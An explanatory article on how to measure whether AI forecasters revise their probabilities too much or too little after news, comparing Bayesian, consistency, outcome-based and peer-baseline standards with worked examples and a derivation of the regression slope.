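# Using comparable forecasters as the baseline for measuring belief-updating errors in AI forecasters

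## What a forecast revision can be compared with

An AI forecaster is a computer program that uses a large language model to estimate the probabilities of future events or the values of unpublished numbers. When news arrives, it gives new estimates. The change from one estimate to the next is a revision, which can be too large or too small for the news behind it. To measure that error, an evaluator needs some idea of how large the revision should have been, but nobody can work that out for most real news. The evaluator can instead look at how comparable forecasters responded to the same news. The revision that their behaviour predicts for the forecaster being evaluated is called a peer baseline.

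### AI forecasters and their revisions

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, count a system as a forecasting agent if a language model contributes to a prediction that someone can later score. In the simplest systems, a user types a question and the model returns a number, but most serious systems do more. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says they usually combine a leading model with a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to take the model through a long research process. The system in Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, runs for up to ten steps per question. At each step the model searches the web, opens a page or calls a data tool, then restates its probability and a short written summary of the evidence for and against. Other systems forecast quantities, such as the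 agents in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), which repeatedly restate their estimates of sixteen US economic indicators for weeks or months, until the official figure comes out.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) rates the top models as equal to people with unusually accurate records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a tournament in which ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the noise (p = 0.935). But these comparisons measure the accuracy of forecasts, and a system can score well because its first forecast on each question was good, even if it updates badly on later news.

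A revision is the change in a forecaster's stated forecast between two dates, or before and after a piece of evidence. Murphy gives the full sequence of forecasts from one run on whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The forecast began at 0.50. It fell to 0.05 after a first search suggested that renaming attempts usually fail, then rose to 0.65 when the agent found the executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches and dropped to 0.28 at submission. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. The last drop shows that a forecast can be revised without a new search result. The model had combined two things already in its notes, both of which suggested that the site used fixed map images that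 someone would have to redraw by hand.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has a similar sequence from another agent, on whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week. The agent started at 0.98 after finding a daily high of $189.33. It then discovered that only prices after the creation of the prediction market counted, and lowered its forecast to 0.58, then 0.47 and finally 0.45. The sequence alone doesn't show whether the first cut was too small, even though two more followed.

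### The revision that Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule gives the right answer whenever its ingredients are available. It is easiest to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On that scale the rule is an addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln( P(evidence if the event will happen) / P(evidence if it will not) )

The fraction inside the last term is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster's starting forecast, the one it holds just before the evidence arrives, is 40%, and the evidence is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it will not. A 40% forecast has odds of 2 to 3, so its log-odds are −0.41. The evidence adds ln 3, or 1.10, which brings the log-odds to 0.69. This corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. The increase of 1.10 is the ideal revision, which is the change in log-odds that Bayes' rule requires,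 given the starting forecast and a correct account of how the evidence arises.

The same evidence should move two forecasters by the same amount in log-odds, but it can move them by different amounts in percentage points. Evidence that takes one forecaster from 40% to 67%, a gain of 27 points, takes another who starts at 90% only to 96%. Both have correctly moved by 1.10 in log-odds. Researchers who measure revisions often use log-odds because the effects of independent pieces of evidence can also be added on that scale. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) show language models the results of biology experiments one at a time and record each change in log-odds as the "weight of evidence" the model gave to that result.

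In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) represent over- and underreaction by multiplying the evidence term by a weight w. A forecaster with w = 1 follows Bayes' rule, one with w above 1 overreacts, and one with w below 1 underreacts. In the example, w = 0.5 would put the forecaster at 54% and w = 1.5 would put it at 78%. This weight is the forecaster's responsiveness, its actual revision as a multiple of the ideal one.

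*The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) defines the two errors by position instead. An agent underreacts if it stops between its starting forecast and the Bayesian answer, and overreacts if it goes past the Bayesian answer. For a yes-or-no question, the two definitions agree when the forecaster moves in the right direction but differ when it moves in the wrong one. A wrong-way move has negative responsiveness, so it counts as extreme underreaction on the w scale, but it is neither error under the definition by position. Language models make wrong-way moves often enough that it makes sense to count them separately.

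### Why nobody can calculate it for a news story

In the Gulf of America question, the agent learned that Google Maps had changed its label. To find the ideal revision, an evaluator would need to know how probable that change was if WorldAtlas was going to follow by July, and how probable it was if WorldAtlas was not. There is no set of similar cases from which to calculate either probability. The agent's evidence also included more than the label change. Each search in Murphy's study returned an average of 7,571 characters of text, and the likelihood ratio has to account for all of it, including what sources chose to publish and which results the search engine returned.

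Guessing the likelihood ratio does not help much, because the result depends on the guess. Suppose a forecaster moves from 40% to 58% after reading a news story. If the story was three times as likely to appear if the event was going to happen than if it wasn't, the forecaster should have moved to 67%, and its responsiveness is 0.66, which is an underreaction. If the story was only one and a half times as likely, the forecaster should have moved to 50%, and its responsiveness is 1.8, which is an overreaction. Two sensible analysts could easily disagree by that much about the ratio for a single news story.

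The ideal revision also depends on what the forecaster already knew. Google's new label adds little for a forecaster that has already taken the executive order into account, since Google was likely to comply anyway. A forecaster that didn't know about the order should revise more, because it also learns most of the news about the order from the label. Two forecasters can therefore revise by different amounts after the same story without either making a mistake.

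Murphy tried to estimate the likelihood term with a language model. For each batch of search results, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would look if the answer were yes and, in a separate call, how typical they would look if it were no. Murphy used the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings as the likelihood term, after adding 0.5 to each to avoid dividing by zero. The resulting formula is a poor standard for judging the agent's revisions because it forecast less accurately than the agent did. On 80 questions, its best version scored 65.73 on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, while the agent's ordinary judgement scored 70.38 on the same evidence. The best version scored lower even though it counted each piece of evidence at 35% of its estimated weight, a discount Murphy chose using those same 80 questions.

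Some researchers do not judge whether a revision is the right size. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, studies everyday inferences. For example, the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, so it has probably rained, but then we learn that a water-splashing festival is going on nearby. Everyone agrees that this makes rain less likely. All fifteen model set-ups in the study moved in the expected direction, by averages of 16 to 29 percentage points. Jhang does not say whether this is too much or too little, because the dataset only includes human judgements of direction.

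### Four standards

An evaluator who wants to judge size after all has four kinds of standard to choose from.

An exact posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence, is available when someone constructs the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two card decks, gave them the mix of suits in each deck and showed them a card. They could then compare every answer with the correct probability.

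Checking whether a forecaster's revisions are internally consistent doesn't require knowing the correct value. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) imagine an observer, Abigail, whose probability of a Republican election win goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Their test applies to the whole sequence of revisions rather than to any single step. On average, a person who follows Bayes' rule moves only as much as her uncertainty falls, so a forecaster that keeps swinging without becoming surer is probably overreacting.

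A revision can be compared with eventual outcomes once many questions have resolved. Igoe and colleagues check whether larger updates went with correspondingly larger differences in how often the hypothesis proved true, and summarise the match as a slope. This slope runs in the opposite direction to responsiveness, so a value below 1 indicates overreaction, meaning the updates were larger than the outcomes justified. A single resolved question is weak evidence, since 0.65 can be a sound forecast for something that then fails to happen.

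The remaining standard is the behaviour of peers.

### The peer baseline

A forecaster's peer set is the group of forecasters whose revisions are compared with its own. Its peer baseline is the revision an evaluator would predict for it from how the peer set revised after the same evidence. The simplest prediction is the leave-one-out mean, which is the group's average revision excluding the forecaster being evaluated, so that its own revision does not affect its baseline.

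Suppose three AI forecasters receive the same news item about the same question. Their starting forecasts differ, so the comparison uses log-odds.

| Forecaster | Before | After | Revision (log-odds) | Peer baseline (log-odds) | Forecast the baseline implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 67% | +1.11 | +0.61 | 55% |
| B | 50% | 73% | +0.99 | +0.67 | 66% |
| C | 30% | 35% | +0.23 | +1.05 | 55% |

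For C, the baseline is the average of 1.11 and 0.99. If C had revised as much as its peers did, it would have gone from 30% to about 55%. It went to 35%, roughly a fifth of the predicted revision. A and B both come out above their baselines, partly because C's small revision lowers those baselines. With so few peers, one unusual forecaster distorts the comparison for all the others.

The comparisons in the table didn't require a likelihood ratio. If the ideal revision was the same for all three, it cancels when an evaluator divides one revision by another, so the evaluator doesn't need to know its value. The evaluator also doesn't have to wait for an outcome, which matters for questions that resolve slowly. For example, people on the website Metaculus are forecasting whether the US Senate will weaken or abolish the filibuster before January 3, 2029. An evaluator can compare peers' revisions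 on that question the same day that news breaks.

The price is that the whole group can be wrong. Suppose the news in the table was only 1.25 times likelier if the event was going to happen. The ideal revision was then 0.22, C got it almost exactly right, and A and B moved more than four times too far. Yet the table would look the same. Something like this happened in Murphy's Gulf of America example, where the agent made five separate runs at the question. The run that ended at 0.28 was the only one to notice the problem of the fixed map images, and the other four finished at about 0.64 on average. A comparison with them would have marked the best-informed run as the outlier. (They would have made a flawed peer set in any case, since the runs shared one model and followed different searches.)

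No standard published procedure appears to use AI systems as one another's baseline in this way. The closest method is EvolveCast, from Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They give a model a news item and compare the change in its probability with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period, across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. They reject the final outcome as a standard because it penalises a forecaster for uncertainty that was reasonable at the time. However, the crowd is made up of people, who may have reacted to other news as well.

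Several methods with similar names score the forecast itself rather than the revision. The Peer score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is the average difference in accuracy between one forecaster and the others on a question, so it can't be calculated until the outcome is known. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) covers proxy scoring rules, which don't need the outcome because they score a forecast against a substitute built from other people's predictions. Under reciprocal scoring, one of the schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), forecasters earn more when they predict what another group of forecasters will say. If every forecaster on a question is now at 60%, for example, that forecast gets the same score whether the forecaster rose from 10% on this morning's news or was already at 59% yesterday. Metaculus averages its scores over the life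 of a question, so yesterday's forecasts count too, but each is scored for its own accuracy, not for whether the news justified the change.

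## Judging revisions without peers: exact answers, consistency and outcomes

A peer baseline would be unnecessary if exact answers, consistency or outcomes were enough to judge how forecasters revise their beliefs after ordinary news. Researchers have applied all three standards to language models, and each has produced clear findings, but under conditions that rarely hold for such news.

### Forecasting a series with a known rule

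Afrouzi and colleagues published a forecasting experiment with exact answers in 2023, using about 207 people recruited online, and two teams have since repeated it with language models. A computer produces a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock:

x(t) = ρ · x(t−1) + shock(t)

The fraction ρ is the persistence of the series. When ρ is 0, each value is unrelated to the last, and when ρ is 1, shocks never fade. The forecaster sees 40 past values and forecasts the next two. It then sees the next value and forecasts again. It has now forecast the same value twice, one round apart, and the difference between those two forecasts is a revision.

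Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 20. The best forecast is 12 for the next value and 7.2 for the one after. The next value turns out to be 32, a surprise of 20. The best forecast for the following value is now 0.6 × 32, or 19.2, up from 7.2, so the ideal revision is 12. The ideal revision is always ρ times the surprise. When ρ is 0, the latest value doesn't help predict later values, so the ideal revision is always zero.

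Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested six models on charts of such series, 100 for each of six values of ρ, and calculated the persistence that each model's forecasts implied. The larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the true persistence when they forecast one step ahead. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study classes as smaller, overstated it, especially when the true persistence was low. People made the same mistake in the original experiment. For example, a forecaster that treats a persistence of 0.2 as 0.6 will forecast 24 after a value of 40, when the right forecast is 8.

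These models are now several generations old, and the advantage of the larger ones was fragile. They, too, overstated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them that the series followed an equation of this form made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

### How much the old evidence counts

The right response to news also depends on how much evidence a forecaster already has. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give heads a 50% chance, but the next toss should move the first person much further. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this distinction. They gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters the results of 64 tosses, either written out in order or as a count of heads and tails.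 They then added 16 new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how much weight it gave the old evidence, measured in new tosses.

The answer should be 64 in both formats. Across the nine models, it ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were written out and from 9 to 151 when they were given as a count, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-32B treated the old tosses as if there were 24 of them in one format and 128 in the other. The sixteen new tosses should carry 16/80, or 20%, of the weight in its revised estimate. They carried about 40% in the first case and 11% in the second, so the model overreacted by a factor of two in one format and underreacted by nearly as much in the other. This matters for forecasting agents because many of them keep written summaries of what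 they have found.

Reasoning mostly solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new tosses. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were summarized as a count or written out. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were also near 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave a count only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave written-out tosses. But this method requires evidence that can be counted, which a news story doesn't provide.

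News articles also often repeat one another. If three outlets carry the same wire report, a forecaster should revise less than it would after three independent reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a task in which the correct forecast is known. Two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and every report has a 65% chance of being correct. The prompt includes how strongly the errors within a source are related. Three "yes" reports from one source should raise a 50% forecast to 86% if their errors are independent, but only to 65% if the reports are copies. At dependence levels of 0.3 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies), the correct forecasts are 74% and 69%.

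Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight. At a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.702 independent ones, and the two models treated them as worth 1.700 and 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, and treated three copies as worth about 2.9 reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna stayed close to its starting forecast, with a responsiveness of about 0.28.

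Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. It also hurt Opus and Sol when the reports were independent, because they threw away good evidence. Such an instruction is reliable only if someone knows how dependent the reports are. The researchers had set the dependence themselves, but a reader of several similar news stories usually has to guess it.

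### The same signal in two tasks

Even an exact laboratory result may not carry over to news, because the direction of the error can depend on the question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024; published in *Econometrica* in 2026) showed this with 279 people. Each participant considered a firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation. Participants knew this and the proportion of firms that were good. After seeing one month's growth, they gave either the probability that the firm was good or its expected growth the next month.

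The two answers should be the same number. If the firm has a 70% chance of being good, expected growth is 70. Participants had to show they understood this formula before starting, and each answered both questions about the same signals in different parts of the experiment. The ideal revision averaged 23.3 points. Participants revised their answers by 14.3 points when they judged the firm and by 32.7 when they forecast its growth, so they underreacted in the first task and overreacted in the second.

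People seem to have used different shortcuts for the two questions. They stayed at the starting probability in 30% of the answers about the firm's type and 22% of the growth forecasts. In another 20% of the growth forecasts, they answered 100 or 0, as if they were certain of the firm's type, and in 12% they repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Showing people their own answer about the firm's type while they made the growth forecast barely reduced the gap.

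Forecasting does not always lead to overreaction. In a version where the signal was only "up" or "down", people underreacted in both tasks, though less when forecasting. They moved 14.2 points when forecasting and 11.0 when inferring, while the ideal was 18.7. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information*, Fan suggests that people may see some problems as inference and others as forecasting, and that researchers need to know which view people take before they can explain biased reactions outside the laboratory.

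Language models can be just as sensitive to the question. In the coin experiment, a model's expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses should be a hundred times its probability of heads on the next toss. Li and colleagues told models that a source had reported a particular rate of heads, then showed them new tosses. One model did not revise the reported rate at all when asked for the expected number, but gave it the weight of 54 tosses when asked about the next toss. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's responsiveness on coins and use the result to correct its forecasts about an election.

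### Revisions that the starting forecast predicts

An evaluator can run consistency checks on real questions. These checks rely on the fact that a person who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect her own forecast to rise or fall. If she did, she should already have changed it.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and is waiting to see whether a report appears. The report has a 60% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her chance of seeing it is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36%. If it appears, she should go up to 67%, and if it doesn't, she should drop to 25%. The rise is larger but less likely, and the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is exactly 40%.

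It follows that over many questions, nobody should be able to predict a Bayesian's revisions from her starting forecasts. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure by fitting a straight line:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × starting forecast + noise

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. A Bayesian should score about zero. A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

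They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept particular papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 on the forecasting questions and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. A score of 0.037 means that with each step of reasoning, a forecast starting at 90% rises by about three percentage points relative to one starting at 10%. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the eighteen scores differed significantly from zero.

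These numbers measure how a model's own reasoning changes its forecast more than how the model responds to new evidence. He and colleagues treated the start of a model's reasoning as its starting forecast and the end as its revised one, and they left the search for new evidence to future work. They used another model, usually GPT-4o, to estimate the probabilities from the text, although its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

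A positive score can also come from starting forecasts that are too close to 50%. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. It then sees the report from the example above, or notices its absence, and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Its 60% forecasts will rise to 63% on average and its 40% forecasts will fall to 37%. That gives a Martingale Score of about 0.32, far higher than any score in the study, even though every revision was the right size for the evidence. This probably doesn't account for all of the results, because scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions, whereas correcting overcautious forecasts should improve accuracy.

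A score of zero is even less informative about the size of revisions. The table shows three forecasters who all start at 40% and wait for the same report.

| Forecaster | Report appears (36% chance) | No report (64% chance) | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% | 40% |
| Ignores the evidence | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Moves twice as many points as it should | 93% | 10% | 40% |

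None of the three forecasters drifts on average, so the starting forecast does not predict the revision and all three pass. The overreacting forecaster may fail later, because a forecast that has overshot to 93% will tend to come back down as more evidence arrives, but the one that ignores all evidence will always pass.

Two other consistency checks have the same gap, since a forecaster that always answers 40% would pass both perfectly. Igoe and colleagues gave models the same biology results in different orders, which should not affect the final forecast. They also showed a model a supporting and an opposing result, both together and separately. The change in its forecast after seeing both should equal the sum of the changes after seeing each alone, but for an untrained Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, the two differed by a factor of almost six in the odds. Training the model to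 give accurate probabilities cut the difference to a factor of less than 1.3.

### Errors that follow revisions

Outcomes can show whether a forecaster ignores evidence, because its errors will then be predictable from the news it ignored. The usual test looks for a related pattern, in which errors are predictable from revisions. Economists often call it the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression, after a 2015 paper by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko:

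outcome − revised forecast = a + b × (revised forecast − starting forecast) + noise

The left side is the forecast error. If b is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than the forecast after an upward revision and lower after a downward one. The forecaster moved in the right direction and stopped too soon, so it underreacted. If b is negative, outcomes tend to fall back after an upward revision, which is a sign of overreaction. For a forecaster that makes the ideal revision each time, b is zero. (The test can't be applied to a forecaster that never revises, since there is nothing to put on the right side.)

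In a simple case where the starting forecast was sound, b can be converted into responsiveness, w, using b = 1/w − 1. Suppose the news justified an increase of 4, but the forecaster raised its forecast by only 2. The outcome will then be 2 higher than the revised forecast on average, so each unit of revision goes with one unit of error and b is 1. A forecaster that moves twice as far as it should has a b of −0.5.

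Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, estimated b for Qwen3-32B in the experiment with computer-generated series, giving it the past values as numbers. The model overreacted at every level of persistence. Its b was −0.456 when persistence was 0 and shrank steadily in magnitude to −0.260 when persistence was 1. People had shown the same pattern.

The responsiveness of about 1.8 that the formula gives for −0.456 badly understates the problem. When persistence is 0, the ideal revision is zero, so any response to the latest value is a mistake. The coefficient b would be −1 if the model had started from the correct forecast each time. But its starting forecasts were also wrong, so part of each revision corrected an earlier error, which pulls b towards zero. If the starting and revised forecasts are equally far off and their errors are unrelated, b is −0.5, close to what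 Gao and colleagues found.

They also tried to correct the bias. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" changed almost nothing, and an explicit warning about extrapolating from recent data left b between −0.438 and −0.150. Further training on about 30,000 examples in which the answer was the best possible forecast brought b to between −0.073 and −0.027, too close to zero to count as a bias. No one knows the best possible forecast for real share prices, so the team trained the model on the returns that followed. Before this training, an extra percentage point of return last month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 0.39 points, whereas afterwards it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points.

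For yes-or-no questions, Igoe and colleagues calculate a slope in log-odds that serves the same purpose, and subtracting 1 from it gives the counterpart of b. Every model they tested had a slope below 1, meaning that it overreacted. The lowest was 0.13, for the untrained Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. A version of Qwen3 that the team had trained had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between these two. Another trained version had the best Brier score in the study, 0.177, but a slope of only 0.41. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have picked this model without noticing that its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been.

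A single coefficient can also hide opposite errors. Kučinskas and Peters (2024), in *Measuring Under- and Overreaction in Expectation Formation*, track forecast errors over the periods after a particular shock. Suppose energy prices push inflation up unexpectedly. If forecasters respond correctly, that shock should not predict their later errors. They underreacted if inflation stays above their forecasts for the next few quarters, and overreacted if it stays below. In inflation forecasts, Kučinskas and Peters find underreaction to shocks that affect the whole economy and overreaction to shocks specific to one forecaster. A regression that mixed the two could find a b of zero for forecasters who react wrongly to both kinds of news. Averaging forecasts also changes the mixture. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, find overreaction by individual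 forecasters but underreaction in their consensus.

### One surprise, many forecasters

Events that no one could have foreseen can affect any test based on outcomes. Suppose ten forecasters read a strong jobs report and correctly raise their forecasts of next quarter's economic growth from 2.0% to 2.4%. A dock strike then holds growth to 1.6%, so all ten upward revisions are followed by an error of −0.8 points. A single strike caused all ten errors and had nothing to do with how the forecasters read the jobs report, yet the errors look like overwhelming evidence of overreaction.

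Good and bad surprises cancel out over a long enough period but not over a short one, and adding forecasters doesn't help because the same surprise affects them all. If the forecasters all revise alike, the standard error of b is roughly the ratio of the typical surprise to the typical revision, divided by the square root of the number of periods. If surprises are typically twice as large as revisions, twelve months of data give a standard error of 2/√12, or 0.58. Perfect forecasters would then show a b above 0.5 or below −0.5 almost 40% of the time, even though a b of −0.5 would normally suggest that they were moving twice as far as they should. An analyst who treated ten forecasters over twelve months as 120 independent observations would calculate a standard error of 0.18 and be much too confident.

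The computer-generated series avoid this problem because each has its own shocks and the researchers can produce as many as they like. Questions about the news are more like the growth forecasts, since one ceasefire may settle twenty questions about the same war. An evaluator who counts them as twenty independent tests will make the same mistake as the analyst.

An evaluator would need 400 months of data, or about 33 years, to get the standard error in the growth example down to 0.1. AI developers replace their models much faster than that. Studies from the autumn of 2026 cover both Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5.

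## How a peer baseline is calculated and what it measures

An evaluator can calculate a peer baseline as soon as a group of forecasters has responded to news. The calculation is short, but its result is easy to misread because a system's average difference from its peers can be zero even if the system reacts much more strongly than they do.

### The calculation

The evaluator first chooses an event, such as a court ruling or the release of an official statistic, and a window around it. Each forecaster's revision is the change from its last forecast before the event to its first forecast afterwards. A long window lets in other news, but a short one can miss part of the response. If the ruling leaked two days early, some forecasters will have revised before the window opened. Policy evaluation has the same problem, because people may react to a law before it takes effect. In *Using Synthetic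 Controls*, Abadie (2020) recommends moving the start date back to before anyone could have reacted. An evaluator who controls what the systems read can measure the revision more cleanly by asking for a forecast, adding the news item and asking again.

The choice of events should not depend on how the forecasters responded. If the evaluator picks events after which a system changed its forecast sharply, the system will seem to overreact, because random error enlarged some of those changes. Scheduled releases are safer because they are set before the forecasters respond.

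The evaluator then expresses the revisions in log-odds. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to limit forecasts to a range, perhaps 1% to 99%. Small changes near the ends of the scale also become large revisions in log-odds. Going from 1% to 2% is a revision of 0.70, about the same as going from 33% to 50%, so a system that rounds to whole percentages can appear to make a large revision when its estimate has barely changed. Forecasts of a quantity such as inflation don't need converting.

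The peer set should consist of comparable forecasters that received the same evidence. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of methods for comparing many people or places over time, likens comparing units with different information to comparing people from differently designed experiments. For choosing comparison regions, Abadie recommends leaving out any that suffered a large shock of their own, which for AI forecasters could mean leaving out a system whose search tool failed that day. He also recommends leaving out regions that the policy being studied may have affected indirectly, and the equivalent here is a peer that reads the forecasts of the system under evaluation.

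The evaluator then averages the revisions of every forecaster except the one being evaluated (the leave-one-out mean). In a group of three, including that forecaster's own revision would reduce its measured distance from the average by a third.

For a single event, the evaluator then subtracts this mean from the forecaster's own revision. With many events, the evaluator can also plot the forecaster's revisions against the peer means and fit a straight line. The slope is how far the forecaster moves, on average, for each unit its peers move.

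### Why the average gap can mislead

No published study appears to have worked out what these two calculations measure when the data are forecast revisions. The derivation below is original, although it uses only standard results about regression with measurement error. It starts from a simple model of a revision, r:

r = βλ + b + u

Here λ is the ideal revision, assumed to be the same for every forecaster, and β is the forecaster's responsiveness. The drift, b, is the forecaster's tendency to move up or down regardless of the news, and u is random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the news or to other forecasters' noise. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, describe economists' forecasts with an equation of the same form.

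The peer mean follows the same equation, with the peers' average values β̄, b̄ and ū in place of the forecaster's own. Subtracting it from the forecaster's revision gives the gap:

gap = (β − β̄)λ + (b − b̄) + (u − ū)

The noise averages out over many events, leaving the difference in drift, plus the difference in responsiveness multiplied by the average λ. Good news makes λ positive and bad news makes it negative, so if the two balance, the average λ is zero and the result does not reflect the difference in responsiveness.

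Suppose a system has a responsiveness of 0.7 and a drift of 0.05. Its two peers have no drift and responsiveness of 0.5 and 0.6, which averages 0.55. The table shows their revisions after four events, assuming no noise.

| News | Ideal revision | System | Peer mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +1.00 | +0.75 | +0.55 | +0.20 |
| Bad | −1.00 | −0.65 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Very good | +2.00 | +1.45 | +1.10 | +0.35 |
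| Very bad | −2.00 | −1.35 | −1.10 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

The average gap of 0.05 is the system's drift. The gap would have averaged 0.275 if only the two good events had happened, and −0.175 if only the two bad ones had. An evaluator could therefore find that the same system revises upwards more than its peers in one month and less in the next, even though the system hasn't changed.

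Good and bad news should roughly balance over a long period, since a Bayesian can't expect her own forecast to rise or fall. The average gap is therefore least informative about responsiveness when the evaluator has the most data.

A quick remedy is to count a gap as positive when the system moved further than its peers in the direction they moved. The four gaps then average 0.225, and the drift cancels out. But this average still depends on how important the events were, and would double if each had been twice as important.

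### The slope measures relative responsiveness

The slope of the fitted line doesn't have this problem. A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. If the peer mean contains no noise, this comes to:

slope = β β̄ var(λ) / ( β̄² var(λ) ) = β / β̄

The variance of λ cancels, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how important the news was. The slope is the forecaster's relative responsiveness. In the table, the slope is 0.7/0.55, or 1.27, and the intercept is 0.05, which is the system's drift.

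The system moves 30% less than it should and its peers move 45% less, so its slope of 1.27 relative to them looks like a 27% overreaction. An evaluator can't detect this from the revisions alone, because doubling every β and halving every λ would leave every revision unchanged. Determining whether 1.27 is an overreaction requires outside information, such as outcomes or questions with known answers.

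The published regression most similar to this one measures accuracy instead of revisions. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2018. They regressed each person's forecast errors on the group's average errors, with a separate intercept and slope for each person. Some people did relatively well in calm periods and others in turbulent ones. A model that forced all the slopes to be equal did not fit the data. Subtracting the peer mean imposes the same kind of restriction on revisions, because it fixes every slope at 1.

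A single slope is also a simplification if a forecaster's responsiveness varies with the strength of the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Large revisions influence a fitted line most, so the slope would mainly describe the forecaster's response to strong evidence. An evaluator with enough events could fit separate lines for strong and weak evidence.

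### How noise shrinks the slope

Language models often give different forecasts when run again on the same question. A revision is the difference between two forecasts, so it contains the errors of both. If each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.35 in log-odds, the revision's error has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

This makes it hard to learn much from one event. After news with an ideal revision of 1, the system in the example should move 0.15 further than its peers, plus its drift. But if all three forecasters have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.61, about four times the difference in responsiveness. As Juodis and Kučinskas point out, a single round of forecasts can't show whether people respond differently to news or are just noisy. An evaluator has to follow the same forecasters over many events.

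More events don't remove every effect of noise, however. Noise in the system's own revisions scatters the points around the line without changing its expected slope, but noise in the peer mean makes the line flatter. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the standard result. The measured slope approaches the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the variable on the horizontal axis, which is the share of its variance that isn't noise. For the peer mean, this gives:

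measured slope = (β / β̄) × β̄² var(λ) / ( β̄² var(λ) + var(ū) )

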